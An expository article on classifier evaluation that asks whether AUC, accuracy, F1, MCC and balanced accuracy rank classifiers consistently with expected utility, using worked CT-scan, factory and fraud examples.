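# Can the area under the ROC curve rank classifiers by their expected utility?

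## Scores, thresholds and the value of a decision

A binary classifier sorts cases into two classes, such as tumour or no tumour, or fraudulent or honest payment. Most classifiers work in two stages, as Ferrer (2022) explains in *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics*. The first stage gives each case a number, called a score, and the second turns that score into a decision. Developers usually have several classifiers to choose from and find it convenient to sum up each one in a single figure. A very common one is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUC, which measures how well the scores separate the two classes. Computing it doesn't require choosing a threshold between yes and no, or deciding how bad each kind of mistake would be.

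Decision theory scores a classifier by the average value of the decisions it leads to. A classifier with an AUC of 0.80 may not lead to better decisions than one with an AUC of 0.75. *Good practices for evaluation of machine learning systems* (2024) gives one reason for doubt, which is that people who receive a yes or a no from a system are judged at one fixed threshold, while the AUC covers all possible thresholds. Baranovski (2026), in *One Curve, Different Weights*, makes the more general point that a measure not tied to one threshold has to average over many, and so has to give each some weight. The AUC gives equal weight to acting on the top 10% of cases, the top 20% and so on, regardless of which of these anyone intends to do.

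### From scores to the area under the curve

The positive class is the one someone wants to detect, and the negative class is the other. A classifier gives each case a score, and a higher score means the case looks more like a positive. The score need not be a probability. The classifier labels a case positive if its score is above a cut-off called the threshold.

Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, give an example small enough to count by hand. One reader rated the computed tomography (CT) images of 109 patients with neurological problems on a scale from 1, definitely normal, to 5, definitely abnormal. In truth, 51 of the images were abnormal and 58 were normal. These human ratings work exactly as a machine's scores would. The prevalence π, the share of cases that are positive, is 51/109, or 0.47.

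If the hospital sets the threshold between 3 and 4, ratings of 4 and 5 count as positive. The reader then catches 44 of the abnormal images (true positives) and misses 7 (false negatives). The reader labels 45 of the normal images negative (true negatives) and 13 positive (false positives). The confusion matrix consists of these four numbers as shares of all cases: 40%, 6%, 41% and 12%. The true-positive rate (TPR, or t) is the share of positives that the classifier labels positive, 44/51 or 0.86. The true-negative rate (TNR) is the share of negatives that it labels negative, 45/58 or 0.78. The false-positive rate (FPR, or f) is 1 − TNR, or 0.22.

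Each threshold produces its own confusion matrix:

| Ratings that count as positive | True positives | False positives | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 only | 33 | 2 | 0.65 | 0.03 |
| 4 and 5 | 44 | 13 | 0.86 | 0.22 |
| 3 to 5 | 46 | 19 | 0.90 | 0.33 |
| 2 to 5 | 48 | 25 | 0.94 | 0.43 |
| all | 51 | 58 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The ROC curve plots TPR against FPR as the threshold moves. It starts at the bottom left corner, where the classifier labels nothing positive, and ends at the top right, where it labels everything positive. A classifier that guesses at random stays on the diagonal between these corners. The AUC is the area under the curve, which is 0.5 for the diagonal and 1 for a classifier that separates the classes perfectly. Joining the reader's points with straight lines gives an area of 0.893.

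The AUC is also the probability that a randomly chosen positive has a higher score than a randomly chosen negative, with ties counting half. Hanley and McNeil check this on the CT images, where 51 abnormal and 58 normal images make 2,958 pairs. The reader rated 33 of the normal images 1. For each of these, 48 abnormal images have a higher rating and 3 have the same rating, so together they contribute 33 × 48 + ½ × 33 × 3 = 1,633.5 points. The normal images with the other four ratings bring the total to 2,642, and 2,642/2,958 is 0.893, the same as the area under the curve. The two quantities are provably equal for any distribution of scores.

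The pairwise reading implies that the AUC depends on the scores only through their order, so any change that preserves the order leaves it the same. It does not depend on prevalence either, because each pair contains one positive and one negative case however rare the positives are. The value of a decision, by contrast, depends heavily on prevalence.

According to the course chapter *Evaluation practices and utilities* (2025), the first papers on evaluation with ROC curves, from the 1960s and 1970s, derived the method from decision theory. They mentioned the area under the curve only as a shortcut that might go wrong.

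### Utilities and expected utility

A utility is a number that measures how good an outcome is, counting everything that matters about it, such as money, time and health. *Utilities* (2025), another chapter of the same course, gives a rough procedure for finding these numbers. The decision maker ranks the outcomes from best to worst and gives the best a utility of 1 and the worst 0. For each outcome in between, they imagine a lottery that yields the best outcome with probability p and the worst with probability 1 − p. The outcome's utility is the value of p at which they would be willing to swap the outcome for the lottery or the lottery for the outcome.

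A yes-or-no classification has four possible outcomes, and the utility matrix lists the value of each. Expected utility is the average utility per case, calculated by multiplying each of the four shares in the confusion matrix by the utility of that outcome and adding the products. Ferrer's expected cost is the same average with the sign reversed, so lower is better.

Averaging in this way, like all the comparisons of expected utility below, assumes that the utility of one decision does not depend on the others. The assumption fails in a ward with three free beds, where flagging a fourth patient achieves nothing. *Utilities* states the assumption as utilities adding up over cases, and warns in a footnote that the whole scheme for making decisions would otherwise have to change.

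A single matrix also gives every case in a cell the same value, which is often a simplification. In *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, Elkan (2001) gives the example of card payments, where approving a fraudulent payment costs the bank the amount of that payment. The entry in a fixed matrix is then an average over payments.

Many different utility matrices rank classifiers identically. Adding 100 to all four entries raises every classifier's expected utility by 100, because the four shares sum to 1, and multiplying all four entries by 3 triples every expected utility. Elkan compares the first change to moving the baseline of the accounts and the second to changing the currency. When all the classifiers face the same test cases, adding a constant only to the two outcomes for positives also preserves the ranking, because it raises every classifier's average by π, the shared proportion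 of positives, times that constant. The same holds for the negatives.

This last point explains why people can assign costs only to mistakes and leave correct decisions at zero. In an example from *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (2025), catching a positive has a utility of 4, clearing a negative has a utility of 1 and mistakes have a utility of 0. In the equivalent cost matrix, missing a positive costs 4, a false alarm costs 1 and correct decisions cost 0. If costs are counted as negative utilities, the two matrices differ by 4 for every positive and by 1 for every negative, whatever the classifier does.

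Elkan makes a well-known criticism of the cost matrix that came with a German credit dataset. In that matrix, refusing a good customer costs 1, lending to a bad one costs 5 and the other two outcomes cost 0. No money changes hands when a loan is refused, whether or not the customer would have repaid, so the two refusal costs should be equal. Elkan shows that the faulty matrix gives the wrong difference in the bank's assets between two groups of four customers, but one of those groups contains two bad customers and the other none. If two classifiers judge the same customers, the faulty matrix and a corrected one rank them alike, because in both, the wrong decision costs 5 more than the right one for a bad customer and 1 more for a good one.

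So the ranking depends only on the prevalence and two gains. D+ is what the decision maker gains by labelling a positive correctly rather than wrongly, and D- is the corresponding gain for a negative. Both gains should be above zero, a requirement that Elkan calls reasonableness. If D- were negative while D+ was positive, the best policy would be to label everything positive without using a classifier.

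### The exchange rate between the two kinds of error

The formula for expected utility becomes short if the starting point is a policy of labelling everything negative. A classifier departs from that policy each time it labels a case positive. If the case really is positive, the departure gains D+, and if it is negative, the departure loses D-. True positives make up a share πt of all cases and false positives a share (1-π)f, so the expected utility, measured against labelling everything negative, is

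πD+ t − (1-π)D- f = πD+(t − m f), where m = (1-π)D- / (πD+).

The number m is the rise in TPR needed to offset one unit of FPR. For a given test set, πD+ is the same for every classifier, so ranking classifiers by expected utility means ranking them by t − m f. Once the prevalence is fixed, the four entries of the utility matrix affect the ranking only through the ratio of D- to D+. Ferrer reaches the same conclusion using costs, showing that every combination of prevalence and costs that produces the same ratio amounts to the same metric.

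The CT reader's best threshold changes with m, while the AUC stays at 0.893. Over all 109 images, the gain against calling every image normal is D+ times the true positives minus D- times the false positives. If catching an abnormal image is worth twice as much as clearing a normal one, so that D+ = 2 and D- = 1, the best threshold counts ratings 4 and 5 as positive, for a gain of 2 × 44 − 13 = 75. If D+ rises to 10, the best threshold counts ratings of 2 and above as positive, for a gain of 455 against 427 at the old threshold. If false alarms are the worse mistake, with D+ = 1 and D- = 2, the best threshold counts only a rating of 5 as positive.

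Suppose a case has probability p of being positive. Labelling it positive rather than negative gains D+ with probability p and loses D- with probability 1 − p, so it raises expected utility when p is above D- / (D- + D+). This fraction is the cost share, c, and Elkan derives the same threshold from the cost matrix. If D+ is ten times D-, c is 1/11, and labelling a case positive raises expected utility once p is just over 9%. In Elkan's example, a bank may rationally refuse a large card payment even though it is most likely legitimate.

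The cost share c depends only on the utilities, but the exchange rate m also depends on the prevalence π: m = (c/(1-c)) × ((1-π)/π). In the clinical example above, D+ is 4, D- is 1 and 1% of the population is positive, so the cost share is 0.2 and the exchange rate is 24.75. Any classifier with an FPR above 1/24.75, or about 4%, therefore does worse than labelling everyone negative, even if it catches every positive.

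A metric is consistent with a utility matrix if it never ranks a classifier above one with higher expected utility under that matrix. When classifiers produce scores and the user can choose the threshold, the comparison should use each classifier's expected utility at its best threshold for that matrix. The user will operate at the corresponding point on the ROC curve, so the other points don't affect the comparison.

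### A factory with two classifiers

Dyrland, Lundervold and Porta Mana (2022), in *Does the evaluation stand up to evaluation?*, open with a story about a factory that makes an electronic component. Some of the components are long-lived and some short-lived, in equal numbers, and each kind belongs in a different device. Short-lived components supply more power and go into expensive devices. Put into a device that needs a long-lived one, they cause extreme damage, then repairs and refunds. A long-lived component in the wrong device does less harm. The factory wants to spot the short-lived components, so they are the positives here. (Dyrland and colleagues treat the long-lived ones as positive, and their true-positive rate is therefore the TNR in what follows.)

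Two classifiers, A and B, label a test set of components. The table shows the share of components in each of the four outcomes and the net gain per component, in an unnamed currency.

| Component and label | Gain | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-lived, labelled long-lived | 15 | 0.27 | 0.43 |
| Long-lived, labelled short-lived | −35 | 0.23 | 0.07 |
| Short-lived, labelled long-lived | −335 | 0.15 | 0.18 |
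| Short-lived, labelled short-lived | 165 | 0.35 | 0.32 |

Accuracy, the share of correct labels, is 0.62 for A and 0.75 for B. B also scores higher on the F1 score and the Matthews correlation coefficient, two popular summaries of the confusion matrix, and on every other metric in the paper's comparison except the share of short-lived components caught, which is 0.70 for A and 0.64 for B. The developers recommend B, but the manager distrusts the metrics and runs both classifiers on parallel production lines for a trial period. A earns 3.5 per component and B loses 3.5.

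The trial was unnecessary, because the expected utilities can be calculated from the table. For A the sum is 0.27 × 15 − 0.23 × 35 − 0.15 × 335 + 0.35 × 165 = 3.5, and for B it is −3.5. The exchange rate m shows where the difference comes from. D+ is 165 + 335 = 500 and D- is 15 + 35 = 50, so with equal numbers of positives and negatives m is 0.1. A has a TPR of 0.70 and an FPR of 0.46, so t − m f is 0.654. B has a TPR of 0.64 and an FPR of 0.14, so t − m f is 0.626. B's FPR is lower by 0.32, but at this exchange rate that offsets only 0.032 of TPR, and A's TPR is higher by 0.06.

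Dyrland and colleagues warn that the classifier that catches more of the costly class is not always the better choice. With another set of gains, in which mistakes about short-lived components still matter more, B wins with 7.3 per component against A's 4.7. Under the formula, A beats B only when 0.70 − 0.46m exceeds 0.64 − 0.14m, that is, when m is below 0.1875. With equal numbers of both kinds, D+ must be more than 5⅓ times D-, and in the original example it is ten times D-.

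They also give a version of the example with tumours in place of components and months of remaining life in place of money. They add 335 to each entry of the matrix so that the worst outcome, immediate death, counts as 0 months. A still leads by 7 units, which are now months of life per patient.

Neither version includes the manager's third option, using no classifier. If the factory labels every component short-lived, half of them earn 165 and half lose 35, for an average of 65 per component. That is far above A's 3.5 and not very far below the 90 a perfect classifier would earn. The trial that the manager thought vindicated A compared two bad options, and neither A nor B should go into production with the labels as they stand.

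A is never the best option. It beats B only when the exchange rate m is below 0.1875, and at those rates labelling everything short-lived beats both classifiers. Labelling everything short-lived remains the best option until m reaches about 0.42. B is best when m is between about 0.42 and 4.6, and above that the factory should label everything long-lived.

A change in prevalence can move a problem from one of these ranges to another. Suppose only a tenth of the components were short-lived, with the classifiers' error rates and the gains unchanged. The exchange rate would rise to 0.9. B would then earn 5.7 per component and A would lose 5.7, while labelling everything short-lived would lose 15 and labelling everything long-lived would lose 20. This is why *Evaluation practices and utilities* warns firmly against "class balancing", which means adjusting a test set until both classes are equally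 common. A balanced test set would lead this second factory to choose the constant answer, which would lose it money. The same chapter notes that in some problems a constant answer is the best possible with the information available, so looking for a better algorithm is a waste of time.

Ranking A against B, by any method, cannot show that both are worse than using neither. Ferrer's normalised expected cost can show this, because it divides a classifier's cost by that of the best constant answer. The AUC ranks A, B and the constant answer in exactly the reverse order of their average gain, which is 65 for the constant answer, 3.5 for A and −3.5 for B. If each label is treated as a score, 1 for short-lived and 0 for long-lived, the AUC is (1 + t − f)/2, which gives 0.75 for B and 0.62 for A. A constant answer ties every pair and gets 0.5.

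If A and B gave scores as well as labels, the manager could do better than choose between their current labels. Lowering either threshold far enough would give the constant answer, which is the top right corner of every ROC curve, and earn 65. A higher threshold might earn more. Ferrer points out that a user who tunes the threshold to the costs never does worse than the best constant answer. The size of the gain depends on the shape of the ROC curve near the chosen operating point, and two curves with the same area can differ a good deal there.

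## Which confusion-matrix metrics match a utility matrix

Accuracy, F1 and most other popular metrics are calculated from the confusion matrix, and so is expected utility once the utilities are known. In the factory example, the classifier that lost money scored better on most of these metrics. Some metrics misrank classifiers only when the decision maker's utilities differ from those built into the formula, while others misrank some classifiers whatever the utilities are. All of these metrics describe a classifier at a single threshold, which makes them easier to check than the AUC.

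### Why the weights have to be constant

Expected utility is a weighted sum of the shares in the confusion matrix, with fixed weights. The weights must be fixed partly because utilities are assumed to add up over cases. Dyrland and colleagues point out that if utilities depended on the counts in the confusion matrix, nobody could value a single decision until the classifier had made all of them.

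The other reason is the independence axiom of decision theory. If we draw one case at random from the test set, the confusion matrix gives the probability of each of the four outcomes, so choosing between classifiers means choosing between lotteries with the same four prizes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) sets out the four axioms for such choices that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944. The first three require a person to be able to compare any two lotteries, rank them transitively and satisfy a continuity condition. The fourth, independence, requires that someone who prefers one lottery to another still prefers it when both are mixed, in the same proportion, with a third. Anyone who satisfies all four ranks lotteries by expected utility, which is linear in the probabilities. *Evaluation practices and utilities*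 accordingly traces the linearity of a sound metric to independence.

For a classifier, the mixing could come from computer outages. Suppose a hospital's computers are down for a random half of scans, and staff treat those scans as negative. This halves every classifier's gain over labelling everything negative, so the better of two classifiers is still better when there are outages.

Some alternatives to expected utility theory drop the independence axiom to allow for risk aversion. Anyone who defends a non-linear metric on those grounds would have to explain what attitude to risk the metric represents.

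Dyrland and colleagues turn linearity into a test for any metric that ranks classifiers on one test set. The numbers of positives and negatives are then the same for every classifier, so the misses follow from the true positives and the false positives follow from the true negatives. A metric passes if its formula reduces to

a × (D+ × share of true positives + D- × share of true negatives) + b.

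Here D+ and D- are constants. Both a and b may depend on the size and prevalence of the test set, but a must be positive. An increasing function of such an expression also passes, because it ranks classifiers in the same order.

When classifiers are plotted with FPR (f) on the horizontal axis and TPR (t) on the vertical axis, those with equal expected utility have the same t − m f, so they lie on a straight line with slope m. The lines for higher and lower utilities are parallel to it. A metric that always ranks classifiers as expected utility does must therefore also have parallel straight lines of equal value. Because m is (1-π)D- / (πD+), dividing the slope by (1-π)/π gives D- / D+, the number of misses that lose as much utility as one false positive. The same division converts the slope of a metric's equal-value line at any point into the ratio the metric implies there. If that ratio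 varies across the plane, no single utility matrix can match the metric.

### Accuracy and the two rates

Accuracy, TPR and TNR all pass. The table shows the utility matrix behind each one.

| Metric | True positive | True negative | Either mistake | Exchange rate m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 1 | 1 | 0 | (1-π)/π |
| TPR | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| TNR | 0 | 1 | 0 | infinite |

Accuracy ranks classifiers correctly when the two kinds of mistake are equally bad. *Selecting a Classification Performance Measure* (Hand, Christen and Ziyad, 2024) describes a population in which between 45% and 49% of every group of similar people are sick. Labelling everyone healthy then gives the highest possible accuracy but detects none of the sick people. This is the best policy if the mistakes are equally bad, because the cost share c is then ½ and everyone's probability of being sick is below ½. If a miss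 is more than 1.22 times as bad as a false alarm, c falls below 0.45 and the best policy is to label everyone sick.

Equal gains are a strong assumption in many of the fields that use accuracy. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, note that in criminal sentencing this assumption equates wrongful imprisonment with wrongful release. They also consider prostate cancer, where treatment can cause erectile dysfunction. In their cost model, treatment harms every patient who receives it and saves those who have cancer, so the two gains are equal only if the harm of treatment is half as bad as death. The team had a language model review 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences. Accuracy was the most common metric for binary classifiers at two of them, ICML (machine learning) and FAccT (fairness), with a share above 50% at each.

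TPR and TNR are extreme cases because each gives one of the two gains a value of zero. Ranking by TPR ignores false alarms, so a system that labels everything positive gets a perfect 1. In the factory example, TPR ranked A above B, which matched the ranking by money, but it would have done so however much false alarms cost, even when B was better. TPR is a sound guide if all the classifiers have the same FPR, because the one with the higher TPR then has the higher expected utility under any utility matrix with a positive D+. Hand and colleagues mention that this can be arranged by fixing the TNR, at 0.9 for example, and comparing the TPRs there.

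### Precision

Precision is the share of true positives among the cases that a classifier labels positive. Its lines of equal value all pass through the origin of the ROC plane, so they are not parallel. At a precision of p, one false positive counts as much as p/(1-p) misses, which is a quarter of a miss at 0.2, one miss at 0.5 and nine misses at 0.9. A classifier that flags only one case, correctly, has a precision of 1 and ranks above one that catches 99 of 100 positives with one false alarm, which has a precision of 0.99.

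Precision does show whether a classifier is better than labelling everything negative. Each true positive gains D+ and each false positive loses D-, so the total is above zero exactly when precision exceeds the cost share c. Hand and colleagues give the example of a fraud detector that correctly labels 99% of fraudulent and 99% of honest card payments. If one payment in a thousand is fraudulent, about 91% of the payments it flags are honest, which they say could be disastrously poor. Its precision is therefore about 9%, so using it is better than flagging nothing if catching a fraud is worth a little over ten times the cost of a false alarm.

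The objection to ranking by precision also disappears if every classifier must flag the same number of cases, K. The number of true positives then determines the whole confusion matrix. Precision, TPR, accuracy and F1 all rise with that number, so they rank classifiers in the same order. Flores and colleagues show that precision and TPR at a fixed K also give the same ranking as a decision-theoretic measure.

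### F1 and its moving price

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and TPR. In counts it is 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN), where TP, FP and FN are the numbers of true positives, false positives and false negatives. In terms of the two rates it is

F1 = 2πt / (πt + π + (1-π)f).

Setting this equal to a constant k and solving for t gives the line of equal F1:

t = (k/(2-k)) × (1 + f(1-π)/π).

In the ROC plane, with false positive rate f and true positive rate t, the points where F1 equals k lie on a straight line with slope (k/(2-k)) × (1-π)/π, where π is the proportion of positives. This slope corresponds to a utility matrix in which a false positive loses k/(2-k) times as much utility as a miss. That ratio is one third at an F1 of 0.5 and two thirds at 0.8, and it reaches 1 only at an F1 of 1. When extended, the lines for different values of k all meet at f = −π/(1-π), t = 0, to the left of the plane.

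The weight F1 gives a false positive relative to a miss varies between classifiers. F1 puts classifiers in the same order as TP/(FP + FN). One more false positive or one more miss adds 1 to the denominator, but a miss also takes 1 from the numerator, and this second loss matters more when the classifier makes many errors. Hu and Dong (2014) reach a related conclusion in *A study on cost behaviors of binary classification measures in class-imbalanced problems* by writing F1 as a risk to minimise. In that form, both kinds of error have the same apparent cost, which depends on how many positives the classifier has missed. The relative weight of a false positive equals TP/(TP + FP + FN), which Hand and colleagues call F* and other fields call the Jaccard coefficient.

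The outage shows what happens when a metric's trade-off between errors changes. The test set has equal numbers of positives and negatives, and one classifier is stricter than the other about what it labels positive. The last three columns give both classifiers' results when the computers are down for half the scans.

| Classifier | FPR | TPR | F1 | FPR with outages | TPR with outages | F1 with outages |
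|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Lenient | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.56 |

F1 favours the strict classifier when the computers are reliable and the lenient one when they are not. By expected utility, the strict classifier is better in both situations if m is above 0.5 and worse in both if m is below 0.5. The two tie when m is exactly 0.5, but F1 then disagrees with expected utility on other pairs. For example, F1 is 0.95 for a classifier with a TPR of 0.90 and no false positives, and 0.93 for one with a TPR of 1 and an FPR of 0.15, but t − m f is 0.90 for the first and 0.925 for the second. No utility matrix therefore agrees with F1 on all these pairs.

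Ferrer isolates the source of the trouble by factorising the formula. For F1, her result is

1 − F1 = (share of misses + share of false positives) / (π + share labelled positive).

The numerator is the error rate, which is an ordinary expected cost. The denominator depends on how many cases the classifier labels positive. Given two classifiers with the same error rate, F1 favours the one that labels more cases positive, which Ferrer finds odd.

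In one of Ferrer's examples, a test set has 100 positives and 900 negatives, and a classifier misses 10 positives and raises 90 false alarms. It makes 100 errors, as many as labelling everything negative would. But its F1 is 180/280, or 0.64, against 0.18 for labelling everything positive, the better of the two constant answers by F1. The two metrics disagree because the error count weights both kinds of error equally, while F1, at a value of 0.64, weights a false alarm a little under half as much as a miss. If a miss really is twice as bad as a false alarm, the classifier's total cost is 110 units, against 200 for the best constant answer, so it is well worth using. Ferrer recommends writing the factor of two into the costs, where others can see it and dispute it.

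Fβ, the weighted version of the metric, does not fully offer that control, because the relative weight of false positives and misses depends on the classifier's score as well as on β. For a classifier whose Fβ is k, one false positive counts as k/(1 + β² − k) of a miss. With β² = 4, that is a quarter of a miss for a perfect classifier and 0.14 of a miss for a classifier whose Fβ is 0.6. Hand and colleagues describe the weights as relative importance set by outside considerations, and people often read β² as the number of false positives equivalent to one miss, but that reading is correct only when k is 1.

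### The case for F1

Hand and colleagues report the main argument for F1, which comes from information retrieval. A search engine correctly leaves out millions of irrelevant documents, and their number should not inflate its score. F1 meets this requirement because it ignores true negatives. Expected utility meets it too, because the total gain over labelling everything negative depends only on the true and false positives. Adding correctly rejected documents raises accuracy, and raises it more for less accurate classifiers, but the ranking stays the same because every classifier gains the same number of correct labels.

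A more theoretical defence starts from weaker axioms. Piérard, Halin and colleagues (2024), in *Foundations of the Theory of Performance-Based Ranking*, propose three conditions that any ranking by performance should meet and show that accuracy, TPR, TNR, precision and F1 can all produce rankings that meet them. Their framework also covers choosing at random between existing classifiers for each case. F1's lines of equal value are straight, so a random mixture of two classifiers always has an F1 between theirs. Independence also requires the lines to be parallel, and F1's are not. The two positions are therefore compatible, because F1 gives a coherent order that no fixed set of utilities produces.

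F1 is not a natural compromise between precision and TPR, though many users treat it as one. In *What Is the Optimal Ranking Score Between Precision and Recall*, Piérard, Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck (2025) measure the distance between two rankings by how many swaps of neighbouring entries it takes to turn one into the other. They show that as β rises from zero, the Fβ rankings move along a shortest path from the ranking by precision to the ranking by TPR (recall), and they define the best compromise as the halfway point. On the leaderboard of a medical imaging challenge with 16 entries, that point was at β = 0.426, and any β of 1.508 or more gave the same ranking as TPR. When positives are very rare, every Fβ ranking approaches the ranking by precision, because the point where the lines of equal Fβ meet moves towards the origin, where the lines of equal precision meet.

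The halfway point gives the fairest mixture of two rankings, which is not what a decision maker needs to know. The formula for the best β takes a median over pairs of competing classifiers, so adding a classifier can change β and reorder the others, even though the harm done by a missed aneurysm stays the same.

### The Matthews correlation coefficient

The Matthews correlation coefficient, or MCC, is the ordinary correlation between the true labels and the predicted ones, with each label coded as 0 or 1. Ferrer factorises it as

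MCC = √(π(1-π) / (q(1-q))) × (t − f),

where q is the share of cases that the classifier labels positive. The factor t − f is linear and passes the test on any one test set. The square root does the damage, because it is smallest when the classifier labels half the cases positive and grows as the labels become more lopsided in either direction.

Ferrer's results for a test set with 500 positives and 500 negatives make this visible. All three classifiers below make 250 errors.

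| Misses | False alarms | Share labelled positive | Accuracy | MCC | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 250 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.80 |
| 125 | 125 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 250 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.67 |

MCC is lowest for the even classifier, whose labels match the true balance of the classes, and the gap between it and the lopsided classifiers widens as classifiers get worse. With 450 errors, MCC is 0.23 for both lopsided classifiers and 0.10 for the even one, while F1 ranges from 0.18 to 0.69 across the three.

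The middle row also shows the results a hospital could expect if it tossed a coin for each case to choose between the other two classifiers. Those two have the same MCC, but the coin toss has a lower one. This violates the independence axiom, under which someone indifferent between two lotteries must also be indifferent between either one and a mixture of them. The F1 of the mixture, by contrast, lies between those of the two classifiers.

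On the plane of FPR and TPR, the curves of equal MCC are arcs of ellipses that run from the bottom left corner to the top right. Their slope varies, so the weight of a false positive relative to a miss changes even among classifiers with the same MCC. The classifiers in the first and last rows of the table have exactly the same MCC, about 0.577, and lie on the same arc. The slope is ½ at the first, where a false positive counts as much as half a miss, and 2 at the last, where it counts as much as two misses.

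MCC's supporters value it as a summary of the whole confusion matrix. Ferrer reports that Davide Chicco and colleagues call it the most informative single score for a classifier that gives yes-or-no labels, but replies that they left expected cost out of their comparison. Unlike F1, MCC uses all four cells, and as a correlation it is a natural measure of how closely the predictions follow the truth. It may be useful for checking whether a classifier has learned anything at all, but its formula has no input for the value of acting on the predictions.

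Dyrland and colleagues concede that MCC comes close to ranking classifiers correctly in one situation, when the classes are equally common and the mistakes equally bad. In their simulated examples of this case, it rises almost in step with expected utility. They consider the agreement useless, because a user has to know the utilities to rely on it, and anyone who knows them can calculate expected utility directly. Something similar happens with near-perfect classifiers. As the errors shrink to zero, the weights that F1 and MCC give to a false positive and a miss become nearly equal, so both metrics rank classifiers much as accuracy does.

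### Picking a winner, and training for one

If a metric fails the linear test, no utility matrix matches its full ranking, but some utility matrix always matches its choice of winner. Suppose the best F1 among a group of classifiers is k. Every other classifier lies on or below the straight line of equal F1 through the winner, so the winner also has the highest expected utility when a false positive loses k/(2-k) times as much utility as a miss. The same argument works for MCC, using the tangent to the arc of equal MCC at the winner's position. In both cases, the ratio between the two losses depends on the quality of the candidates, and nobody chose it.

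*Principled Algorithms for Optimizing Generalized Metrics in Binary Classification* (Mao, Mohri and Zhong, 2025) builds a training method on this equivalence. The method covers any metric that is a ratio of two weighted sums of the four outcomes, such as Fβ and the Jaccard coefficient. The paper proves that a classifier achieves the best possible ratio exactly when it minimises an expected cost whose weights depend on that ratio. Because the best ratio isn't known in advance, the algorithm uses binary search to look for it, solving cost-sensitive problems along the way. If the best attainable F1 is k, the classifier that attains it maximises (2-k) times the true positives minus k times the false positives.

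This makes F1 easier to optimise. A price of k/(2-k) corresponds to a cost share c of k/2, so the threshold that maximises F1 labels a case positive when its probability of being positive exceeds half the best attainable F1. Suppose two kinds of fraud cause identical losses and identical annoyance to customers, but a bank can reach an F1 of 0.9 on one and only 0.4 on the other. To maximise F1 on each, the bank would block payments above a fraud probability of 45% for the first and 20% for the second, solely because the second is harder to detect.

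The choice of metric can also change the fitted classifier. Hand and colleagues fitted the best straight boundary between two simulated classes under each of MCC, error rate and F1, and the three boundaries lay at very different angles.

### The dispute over balanced accuracy

Balanced accuracy is the average of TPR and TNR, or (1 + t − f)/2. Its lines of equal value are straight and parallel, with a slope of 1. Dyrland and colleagues nevertheless class it among the metrics that violate decision theory, as does *Evaluation practices and utilities*. Ferrer (2025), in *No Need for Ad-Hoc Substitutes*, treats it as a special case of expected cost.

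The disagreement is about the weights in balanced accuracy, which equals TP/(2π) + TN/(2(1-π)), where π is the prevalence and TP and TN here are shares of all cases. Ferrer interprets the weights as costs, each inversely proportional to how common the class is, and Hu and Dong derive the same costs. At a prevalence of 10%, a miss counts as much as 9 false alarms, and at 1%, as much as 99. Dyrland and colleagues require D+ and D- to be constant across test sets, but these weights change with the prevalence.

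Ferrer is right about any single test set. Every classifier faces the same prevalence, so the weights are constant, and balanced accuracy ranks the classifiers correctly for a decision maker whose costs have the same ratio as the weights. Dyrland and colleagues designed their test for comparisons on one test set, where their extra requirement cannot change a ranking.

This requirement matters when someone keeps using the same metric as prevalence changes. Suppose a miss is 9 times as bad as a false alarm, and one classifier has a TPR of 0.70 and an FPR of 0.10, while another has 0.85 and 0.20. The second has the higher balanced accuracy at any prevalence, 0.825 against 0.80. At a prevalence of 10%, the exchange rate m is 1 and this ranking is correct. If a prevention programme lowers prevalence to 5%, m rises to 2.1 and the first classifier becomes the better choice. Balanced accuracy still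 ranks the second higher because it now implies that a miss is as bad as 19 false alarms rather than 9, although the harm from a miss has not changed.

Hu and Dong see this behaviour as a virtue. They call a metric proper for imbalanced problems if an error on the rarer class counts for more than an error on the common one, and by this definition balanced accuracy is proper while F1 and MCC are not. Dyrland and colleagues treat the same inference, from rare to valuable, as a cognitive bias. Their view is better supported, because a condition can be both rare and harmless, and rarity does not make the harm of a miss exactly inversely proportional to the prevalence. The rule of thumb appeals to people because rare conditions are often serious.

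### Values that belong to a whole set of results

All of this assumes that utilities add up over cases, and in search they do not. The first relevant document may answer the question, and the tenth may repeat the first. Ten irrelevant documents may be a minor nuisance when scattered through a long list but a serious problem when they are the only results the searcher sees. A defender of F1 could argue that searchers judge the list as a whole, so a metric for the list need not be a sum over documents.

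The premise is sound, but it does not justify using F1. A list of ten different relevant documents and a list of ten copies of one relevant document can have the same confusion matrix. Any metric calculated from the matrix alone, linear or not, then gives both lists the same score.

Decision theory can handle such cases by changing what counts as an outcome. *Utilities* does this for a supposed counterexample to the independence axiom, in which a gambler turns down a near-certain small win for a coin flip that may lose her 10,000 dollars. She cares about thrills and hardly at all about money, so her choice maximises expected utility once the outcomes describe thrills. For search, the outcome is the list that a query produces, and each list has a utility. Expected utility is then the average utility over queries, and it is still linear in the share of queries that produce each kind of list.

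Averaging F1 scores calculated separately for each query gives an expected utility for a searcher whose satisfaction with each list of results equals its F1, but calculating a single F1 from one confusion matrix that pools the documents from all queries does not. Using the average still requires evidence that F1 matches the searcher's satisfaction. It is a poor match for someone who needs one good answer, or for a patent lawyer who can lose a case by missing a single document.

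## Why AUC misorders some classifiers under every utility matrix

The linear test applies to metrics calculated from a single confusion matrix, but the AUC depends on the confusion matrices at every threshold. We therefore can't use the test to tell whether the AUC agrees with some utility matrix. Expected utility depends only on the confusion matrix at the best threshold, so to compare it with the AUC, we first have to find that threshold on the ROC curve.

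### How utilities pick a point on the curve

Operating points with equal expected utility lie on a straight line whose slope is the exchange rate m, and higher lines mean higher utility. If we slide a line of slope m down from above the curve, the first point it touches is the best operating point, which gives the best threshold. The line's intercept on the vertical axis is that point's t − m f. Given several curves, the best classifier is the one whose curve touches the line with the highest intercept, as Dyrland and colleagues explain.

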